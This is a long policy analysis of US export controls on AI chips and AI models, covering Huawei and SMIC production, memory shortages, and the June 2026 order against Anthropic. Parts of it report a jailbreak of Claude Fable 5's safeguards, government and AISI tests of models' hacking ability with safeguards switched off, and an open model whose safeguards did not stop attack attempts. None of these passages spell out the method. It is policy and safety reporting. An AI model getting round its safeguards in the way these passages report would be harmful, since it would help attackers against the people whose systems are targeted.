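The middle column comes from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The article openly argues for keeping the controls, but its high case is deliberately generous to Huawei, assuming twice as many chips as the highest public estimates for 2025.

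## How far can China replace American chips with its own?

The American government can threaten or persuade the sellers of smuggled and rented Nvidia chips. It has much less influence over chips that Chinese companies design, make and buy. Chinese companies are buying far more of these chips than they did two years ago, but the chipmakers are short of advanced memory and still depend on foreign machinery.

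### The move away from Nvidia

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei earned $7.5 billion from them in 2025 and expects about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces about 80 per cent of the AI compute from Chinese chip designers. Cambricon is its main Chinese rival, and smaller companies such as MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX also sell AI chips.

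Nvidia still had 66 per cent of the Chinese market in 2024, two years after the controls began. In 2026 Jensen Huang said its share had dropped to zero. Sales then briefly recovered. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, close to the $3 billion that Huawei's forecast implies for an average quarter. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s before Nvidia stopped shipping.

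Pressure from Beijing explains much of Nvidia's decline. The government has told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, and it is pushing Chinese suppliers to meet as much as 80 per cent of domestic demand.

Chinese chipmakers cannot keep up with demand. Huawei's Ascend 910C had sold out by late August 2026, although Chinese chips could not fully replace the H200 (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of its next chip, the Ascend 950DT, by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 would provide 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, the B300 provides more than six times as much.

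### The cost of changing software

A company that switches from Nvidia's chips also has to give up CUDA, the software most AI developers use to program them. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. Software can matter as much as hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

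The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek again before it released V4 in April 2026, and Huawei's systems could run that model on the day it came out. Running a finished model is easier than training one, because engineers can tune the software for one fixed set of calculations. Training keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, and a fault in a few of them can hold up the rest.

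Switching should get somewhat easier with time. The Ascend 950 supports CUDA's style of programming, unlike earlier Ascend chips. Tao (2026) writes in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that vLLM, a free program for running models, now supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei systems. Once someone has done that work for a popular model, its other users don't have to repeat it.

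### Designing around a weak factory

The Ascend 950 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, half the speed of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. It is also slower than its predecessor, the 910C.

Huawei probably accepted the lower speed to improve its yield, the share of chips from a production line that work. Defects fall more or less at random on a silicon wafer, so a large die (a single piece of silicon) is more likely to contain one. A simple formula for the yield is:

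Y = e^(−dA)

A is the area of the die and d is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip and assumes that 70 per cent of these chips work. At the same defect density, the yield would be 18 per cent for the 910C's dies, which measure about 665 square millimetres, and 35 per cent for the 950's, which measure about 400. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so a wafer of 950 dies gives roughly 3.3 times as many working dies as a wafer of 910C dies, and twice the working silicon.

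Huawei also designed the 950 around a shortage of memory. The 950PR, which makes up about half of Huawei's planned production in 2026, appears to use slower memory instead of HBM. Huawei intends it for reading a user's question, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data from memory. The 950DT has HBM and is better at writing the answer, which requires the chip to read the model from memory repeatedly.

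Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72. CloudMatrix uses nearly four times as much electricity.

### SMIC's output

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's Ascend 950 with a 7-nanometre-class process that fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, uses a newer process, which fits 224 million, for Nvidia's Rubin generation. SMIC's chips also take longer to make. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished product, while TSMC needs about three months for similar work.

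SMIC could still make more Ascend dies than Huawei can use. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, forecasts that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Tom's Hardware describes a plan for a fivefold increase to 100,000, which implies a starting point of only 20,000. About 150 dies of the 950's size fit on a wafer. If 35 per cent work and each chip needs two, a wafer is enough for about 26 chips, so 1.5 million chips would take about 58,000 wafers. That is about one month of SMIC's output on the higher estimate and three months on the lower one. Phone chips and Cambricon's processors need some of the same capacity, but Huawei would run out of memory before it ran out of dies.

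Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in breach of American controls, through another company that ordered them on its behalf. Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out by mid-2026.

### Lithography

The wavelength of light in a lithography machine limits how fine a pattern it can print. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is their only commercial maker, and export controls keep it from selling them to China. SMIC uses the previous type, immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print through a film of water. SMIC can reach the 7-nanometre class with these machines by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and adds defects.

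China has begun to make immersion DUV machines. A state-backed company in Shanghai was due to deliver the first ones in 2026 to the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make these machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

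The forecast may still be right about scale. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) gives the Chinese target as five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. The first buyers also have to find out how reliable the machines are in daily use.

China's EUV effort is much further behind, and its prototype machine has not made any chips. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source, which is far too weak for commercial chipmaking. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the light source three to five years from mass production, and it is only one part of the machine. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese versions of the most advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

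### What the Netherlands and Japan allow

American controls on chipmaking tools depend heavily on the Dutch and Japanese governments. Under a rule from December 2024, the United States claims authority over any chipmaking tool that contains a chip made with American technology, which includes almost every tool made outside China. But the rule exempts companies based in the Netherlands, Japan and some other countries that have similar controls, as AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) explains.

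Dutch and Japanese companies can sell China some tools that American companies cannot. Patel and colleagues found that the two governments often match a new American control six months late or not at all, and that Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of equipment. ASML can still sell China some older immersion machines, including a model that can make 7-nanometre chips. Japanese law also gives the government less power to block sales to particular companies. In 2024 Japan lobbied against strict American limits on CXMT, because the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron gets about 45 per cent of its revenue from China. Washington left CXMT off its Entity List.

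AI Frontiers recommends that the United States press Japan and the Netherlands harder and, as a last resort, end Japan's exemption. This could close real gaps, but treating allies this way is risky. The ban on EUV machines, probably the most effective part of the tool controls, relies on Dutch cooperation.

The controls also leave out the machines that bond one finished die on top of another. Huawei plans to stack two layers of circuits in its AI chips from 2030, which could nearly double the number of transistors in a given area without better lithography. Besi, a Dutch company that makes these machines, got about 27 per cent of its revenue from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent by the fourth quarter.

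### High-bandwidth memory

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit on Chinese AI chips in 2026. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all the world's HBM. On 2 December 2024 the United States announced restrictions on sales to China of all but older kinds, but it did not require full compliance until the end of the month. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in that time. Together with earlier purchases, this gave Chinese companies a stock of 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI expects them to use up what is left in 2026.

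CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is supposed to replace this foreign supply. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that CXMT devoted about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and that this would rise to nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026. It estimates that the yield of CXMT's HBM3, the generation used in the H100, is about 25 per cent, because only about 35 per cent of the individual memory dies work and about 70 per cent of the finished stacks do.

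For the next generation, HBM3E, CXMT's yield is 20 to 30 per cent, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, according to Reuters figures cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). CXMT would therefore need nearly three times as many wafers to make the same amount. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's samples performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT planned to start limited production by the end of 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei is shipping its own brand of HBM but has not named the manufacturer.

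CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM. A worldwide shortage has made ordinary memory extremely profitable, and a wafer of it holds more than three times as much data as a wafer of HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the government to push CXMT towards HBM anyway.

Smuggled HBM fills some of the gap. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors, which they could export legally, so that buyers in China could remove it. Chinese companies pay unofficial sellers up to several times the normal price for HBM.

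### Three forecasts

Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis and the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, have all forecast Huawei's output. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council in late 2025, argues for keeping the controls and gives a median and a high forecast.

| | Patel and colleagues, 2025 | McGuire, 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's AI chips in 2026 | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM | 1 million, or 2 million in the high case | 1.5 million |
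| Nvidia's AI chips in 2026 | No forecast | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's | No forecast | Under 3 per cent, or 4 per cent in the high case | Under 4 per cent |
| Main assumption | HBM sets the limit | Output grows quickly from public estimates for 2025 | Each source of memory supports a certain number of chips |

McGuire meant the high case to be very generous to Huawei. It assumed 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest estimate McGuire accepted, but Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. The high case may therefore be the better guide to 2026, and even in that case Huawei's share is very small.

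Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, and concluded that Huawei would make fewer chips than the year before. Epoch AI's estimate for chips with Chinese HBM is almost the same, at 240,000. Its total is much higher because it also counts 750,000 950PRs without HBM, 430,000 910Cs with HBM from the stockpile or from smugglers, and 80,000 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading models. They were roughly right about Chinese HBM but underestimated how far Huawei would redesign its chips to work without HBM.

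AI Frontiers gave a higher estimate, that Chinese HBM would be enough for about 600,000 chips as good as the H100. Downing's report makes this look much too high, and even 240,000 may be optimistic. But those 240,000 chips are only about 14 per cent of the compute in Epoch AI's forecast, so a shortfall would not change Huawei's position much.

### Why Huawei's share can fall while its output rises

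In McGuire's high case, Huawei's output rises from 800,000 chips in 2025 to four million in 2027, but its compute falls from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent. Each Ascend 950 has only about two-thirds of the 910C's arithmetic speed, so five times as many chips provide a little over three times the compute. For the ratio to fall that far, Nvidia's compute would have to grow about eightfold over the same two years, through more chips and much faster ones. Google and other American companies also make AI chips, so Huawei's share of world compute is even lower.

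More memory alone will not be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese makers, and 2.7 times as much compute for each gigabyte, which gives it about 200 times as much total compute. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 to 1, but Nvidia's chips will have nine times as much compute per gigabyte, so Nvidia will still have about 100 times as much total compute.

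Epoch AI also tested an optimistic case for 2030, in which China makes 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, at most 18 per cent of what Nvidia may produce in 2028. Huawei's lag in chip speed also hardly changes. Its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

### Effective denial in 2026

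Chinese companies also have smuggled, rented and licensed chips, so Huawei's output alone does not give the effect of the controls. The formula for effective denial can combine all these sources, with compute that Chinese companies gained in 2026 as the quantity. The inputs are rough:

- **Demand.** China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. The same share of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 would be 4.6 to 5.75 million.
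- **Chinese chips.** The low and high cases use McGuire's one million and two million Huawei chips, and the middle case uses Epoch AI's 1.5 million. Each adds a quarter for other Chinese makers.
- **Quality.** Converting to H100-equivalents already allows for lower arithmetic speed, so the weight covers only software and memory. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C does 60 per cent as much work as an H100, although its peak speed is about 79 per cent as high. That gives a weight of about 0.75. The 950PR's slow memory justifies a lower one in the other cases.
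- **Smuggled chips.** The figures are Epoch AI's for 2025, on the assumption that smugglers delivered about as much in 2026.
- **Rented chips.** Chinese companies were on course to rent about one million H100-equivalents abroad by the end of 2026. The cases assume that half, three-quarters or all of this was new that year.
- **Licensed chips.** At about $25,000 each, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales would be nearly 100,000 H200s, some of which may still be in Hong Kong.

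| Millions of H100-equivalents | Low supply | Middle | High supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips × quality | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 1.1 × 0.6 = 0.66 | 1.6 × 0.75 = 1.20 |
| Smuggled | 0.19 | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Rented abroad | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Licensed | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.14 | 1.97 | 3.60 |
| Wanted | 5.75 | 5.20 | 4.60 |
| Effective denial | 80% | 62% | 22% |

The extreme cases are unlikely because each assumes that every estimate is wrong in the same direction. In the middle case, export controls and Beijing's own import limits together kept Chinese companies from getting about three-fifths of the compute they wanted.

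American chips make up two-thirds of what Chinese companies gained in the middle case, even though Nvidia has almost no official sales left in China. Effective denial would have been 75 per cent instead of 62 without any Chinese chips, and 77 per cent without any rentals. The November rule on rentals could therefore reduce Chinese companies' supply slightly more than losing a year of production by Huawei and its rivals would.

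The demand estimate is the weakest number. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. If Chinese demand for chips were only in that proportion, it would be about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, and effective denial in the middle case would be 32 per cent. McGuire argues that Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they cannot get chips, which would make the higher estimates of demand more realistic.

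### Did the controls cause the drive for self-reliance?

China was trying to build its own chip industry years before the United States first restricted AI chips in 2022. The Chinese government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and in 2015 it made them a priority of its industrial plan, Made in China 2025. Huang says the American policy has "already largely backfired", and critics of the controls often add that refusing to sell gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. The strongest version of that claim, that the controls started the effort, does not fit these dates.

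CXMT is an example of how much of the industry was under way before the export controls. It was founded in 2016, and funds owned by the city of Hefei provided 80 per cent of the money for its first phase. It built on patents and documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and hired engineers who had worked abroad. The state funds kept paying through nearly a decade of losses, which had reached about 37 billion yuan when CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025.

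Huawei is better evidence for the critics. In 2020 Washington cut it off from TSMC, which had made its best chips. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but by 2024 it was spending $7.3 billion a year, the fourth most of any company in the world. It has also created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. Huawei would have had little reason to do this if it could still order chips from TSMC.

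The controls may also have brought Huawei the customers it needed to improve its software. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading AI companies kept finding its faults, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese companies could now do the same for Huawei's software, CANN. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its V4 model, but not Nvidia or AMD. Chinese companies still choose Nvidia when they can get it, though, so Huawei could get less of this help if the controls were lifted.

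But the controls also cut Huawei off from much of what it needed to increase production. Patel and colleagues estimate that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than five million Ascend chips in 2026, over three times Epoch AI's forecast. It might not have sold them all, since without the controls it would also have had to compete with Nvidia. Even so, the controls have so far held back Chinese production more than they have encouraged it.

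These are the histories of a few large companies, so we cannot infer from them how much a typical Chinese chip company changed its plans. Estimating that would require comparing the research spending and patents of companies that lost a foreign supplier with those of similar companies that did not. The evidence from CXMT and Huawei suggests that the controls sped up an existing programme and directed more of its money towards tools and Huawei's own fabs.

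Resuming sales would probably not undo this. One argument for approving the H200 was that Chinese companies with access to American chips would not want Huawei's, but the Chinese government can overrule the buyers. McGuire thought Beijing had blocked the weaker H20 to bargain for better chips, but Beijing has since held back the H200 too.

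## Can export controls on AI models hold?

Chinese companies got only about two-fifths of the new compute they wanted in 2026. Yet at the start of December the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best American models on public sale. A buyer blocked by export controls who cannot make a chip may still be able to copy a model, use it from abroad or train an imitation.

The United States has twice tried to apply export controls to models themselves. It never enforced its first control, a rule on model weights, and withdrew its second, an order to a single company, after 18 days.

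### What a government can control

A government can try to control a model's weights, access to the running model, the answers it produces, or the know-how for building it.

Weights are the most like an ordinary good. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers them the best fit for export law because they are the technology itself. A developer can also keep them at home and still serve customers all over the world, but one leak is enough to lose control of them. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, puts Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Unlike a smuggled chip, stolen weights can be copied any number of times.

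The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model, and that users can often undo its training to refuse dangerous requests.

A company that sells access to a closed model over the internet can cut off a customer in seconds, which a chip seller cannot do after a sale. However, a customer needs only an account and a connection, and the company may not know the customer's nationality. A customer in a permitted country can also pass the model's answers to someone in a forbidden one.

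Export law already covers some technical information, so in principle it covers a model that gives out such information. Just Security points out that the law assumes one known party sending a fixed document to another, whereas a model writes new text on demand for users who may be anonymous. No exporter could apply for a licence for each answer. Developers instead use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and sometimes harmless ones.

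Know-how spreads through people and published research. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American AI companies were born abroad. A strict rule on sharing know-how with foreigners would therefore stop many of the companies' own engineers from working.

### Encryption in the 1990s

American controls on encryption ran into the copying problem 30 years ago. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Businesses wanted it for electronic commerce, while intelligence and police agencies feared losing information they relied on.

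Until 1996 the State Department treated encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A machine that tries a billion keys a second needs about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key, a little over two years for every 56-bit key, and far longer than the age of the universe for every 128-bit key. The limit therefore let American companies freely export only products that a government could break.

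In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. For two years, companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop "key recovery", a built-in way for someone other than the user to get the key. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length after a single review.

Foreign buyers did not have to accept weak keys or key recovery, because they could buy from suppliers outside the United States. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. At least 167 of them used strong encryption, and the foreign products were on average about as good as American ones, so the quality weight was close to 1. Supply was unlimited, because a software company can sell another copy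 at almost no cost. Effective denial was therefore close to zero for buyers who looked for strong encryption.

The survey counted products, so it does not show how many people looked for them. Many probably used whatever came with their American software. The limit may therefore have kept ordinary traffic readable for some years, even though it could not stop a careful criminal or a foreign army from using other products.

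The government gave way on 14 January 2000, when new rules let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length. Diffie and Landau record in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that the industry considered this a victory. Congress had been considering bills to loosen the controls, and software authors had challenged the controls in court as limits on free speech. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists controls that remained, including a review before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

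AI models spread as easily as encryption software but are much harder to make. A few good programmers could write an encryption product from published mathematics, but a leading AI model needs thousands of chips and a large research staff, so very few companies can produce a substitute. The encryption case is therefore a good guide to what happens once someone publishes an equal model, but not to how soon someone will do so.

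### The weights rule of January 2025

The Biden administration's rule of 13 January 2025 took account of open-weight substitutes. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule required a licence worldwide for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations. It did not cover open-weight models, because they were published material. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since a buyer who was refused the closed model could download the better one.

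Officials would normally refuse licences for companies based outside the United States and 18 friendly countries and territories. Companies inside that group could receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad on controlled American chips, so a developer could not avoid it just by training a model in another country.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule, which it said "stifled American innovation". BIS formally removed the licence requirement for weights in November 2026.

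The rule would probably have changed little for the leading developers, which already kept their weights secret for commercial reasons. It would have mattered most for a company that wanted to put a copy of its model in a foreign data centre. The threshold would have needed frequent revision, like the computer speed limits of the 1990s, because better training methods produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. The exemption tied to open-weight models meant the controls could protect only the closed developers' current lead.

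### The order of 12 June 2026

The second attempt targeted access. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation.

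Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. In its tests, several less capable models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

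One of those models was Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model. If Anthropic's tests were sound, a buyer who was refused access could already get the skill described in the Amazon report elsewhere, so denying it achieved nothing. The government could reply that it was worried about the capabilities a better jailbreak might unlock. Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model.

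### How the order ended

On 26 June Commerce loosened the order to let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and those of Anthropic. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company in return trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also rejects more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research.

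Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. In early August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for such models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only.

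The order worked more like a product recall than an export control, because it took the models away from American companies as well as foreign ones. This gave the government and Anthropic about two weeks to deal with a fault. A lasting ban on foreign users would have required Anthropic to verify who its customers were. Some foreign customers responded by looking for models that Washington could not switch off.

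### Is access an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Commerce cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce had never used this second power to require licences for every foreign person.

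The larger legal problem is whether a person who sends a question to a model and gets an answer has received an export. BIS has advised in the past that using software remotely is not an export, advice that also allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the rule on foreigners inside the United States applies only to a "release" of technology or source code, and that users of Fable 5 never see its weights or code.

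Commerce could answer that a user can learn enough from a model's answers to build a similar one, so access amounts to a release. The essay's reply is that the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner an ordinary finished program as a release, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contains information necessary for building or using a controlled item, such as a hacking tool. That would support blocking certain answers, but it gives much weaker support to a ban on all foreign use, unless the company's safeguards don't work.

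A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew it a week later. The House had passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests many members thought the agency lacked that power. The November rule on rented compute largely avoids the problem, because it requires a licence for shipping the chips to the data centre rather than for using them from abroad.

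### How far open-weight models trail

The main substitute for a buyer refused a closed American model is an open-weight one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between the two with an index that scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the time between the first day a closed model on public sale matched its score and the day its weights came out.

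| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, United States) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon, United States) | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model. Closed models had first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier, and this gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model arrives. Kimi K3 came out about 100 days before K3.1 Pro. If no other open-weight model overtook Kimi K3 in between, the gap grew from 95 days to about 195 and averaged nearly five months. That average helps to reconcile Raschka's figures with those of Epoch AI, which puts the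 average gap since January 2026 at four months.

Other tests give longer gaps. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found gaps of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be a better guide to ability, because developers can practise on public questions. However, the analysis is older than K3.1 Pro. Raschka also notes that the closed developers may have had models at these levels before releasing them, which would make the true lag longer.

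K3.1 Pro scored above Fable 5. By that rough measure, even if the refusal of Fable 5 had lasted, a buyer refused on 12 June could have downloaded a better general model on 4 November, less than five months later.

### The gap in hacking

AISI compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

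Kimi K3 followed in July, and AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The worst outcome for a victim is an attacker running any program on their machine. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on 20 on average.

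In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The network had no active defenders, and AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores overstate the help a paying customer would have got. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A hostile user could therefore have found Kimi K3 more useful, despite its lower scores.

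The wide gap of July may not have lasted. Maier describes how Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent on a hacking test, down from 90.5 before Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from its training, but its predecessor had scored only 33. Moonshot's choice did more to limit the hacking skill of freely available models than any American rule could have, since the United States does not control what a Chinese company publishes.

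### Distillation

American officials attribute much of this progress to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. This can save much of the work of finding good training methods and writing good examples. But distillation can pass on only what appears in those answers, and the developer still has to pay for the compute to train and run the new model.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

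It is uncertain how much distillation has helped narrow the gap between American and Chinese models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

The hacking results are some evidence on both sides. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains Kimi K3's uneven skills. This would make sense, because closed models block many requests for help with attacks, so their answers contain little to learn hacking from. But K3.1 Pro scored much higher on hacking only about three months later. Maier reports that Moonshot had given the new model far more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.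 If the new model did not learn to hack from closed models, it probably learned through Moonshot's own training.

An access control could slow distillation, but only if the developer can identify the people doing it. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for everyone because it did not know who its users were, and the same problem makes it hard to catch a distiller who opens accounts under other names. A developer can rule out distillation completely only by keeping a model private, which means giving up sales.

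### How much time model controls can buy

Controls on closed weights can hold for as long as developers keep the weights secure, but they protect only the developers' lead over open-weight models. In late 2026 that lead was about two to six months on general tests, and it may have been longer on private tests and for unreleased models. Blocking particular answers can protect a narrower set of skills, and the June episode suggests that a developer can repair a known weakness in about two weeks.

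Delaying a model's public release gives the people who defend computer systems more time to find and repair flaws, if they get the model first. Suppose a developer gives them a model on 1 January and sells it to the public on 1 March, and an equal open-weight model appears 64 days later, on 4 May. The defenders have had 123 days to work, compared with 64 if everyone had got the model on 1 March. The extra time helps only if defenders use it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which opposed the June order, accepts that a control can gain time but argues that delay alone does not make anyone safer.

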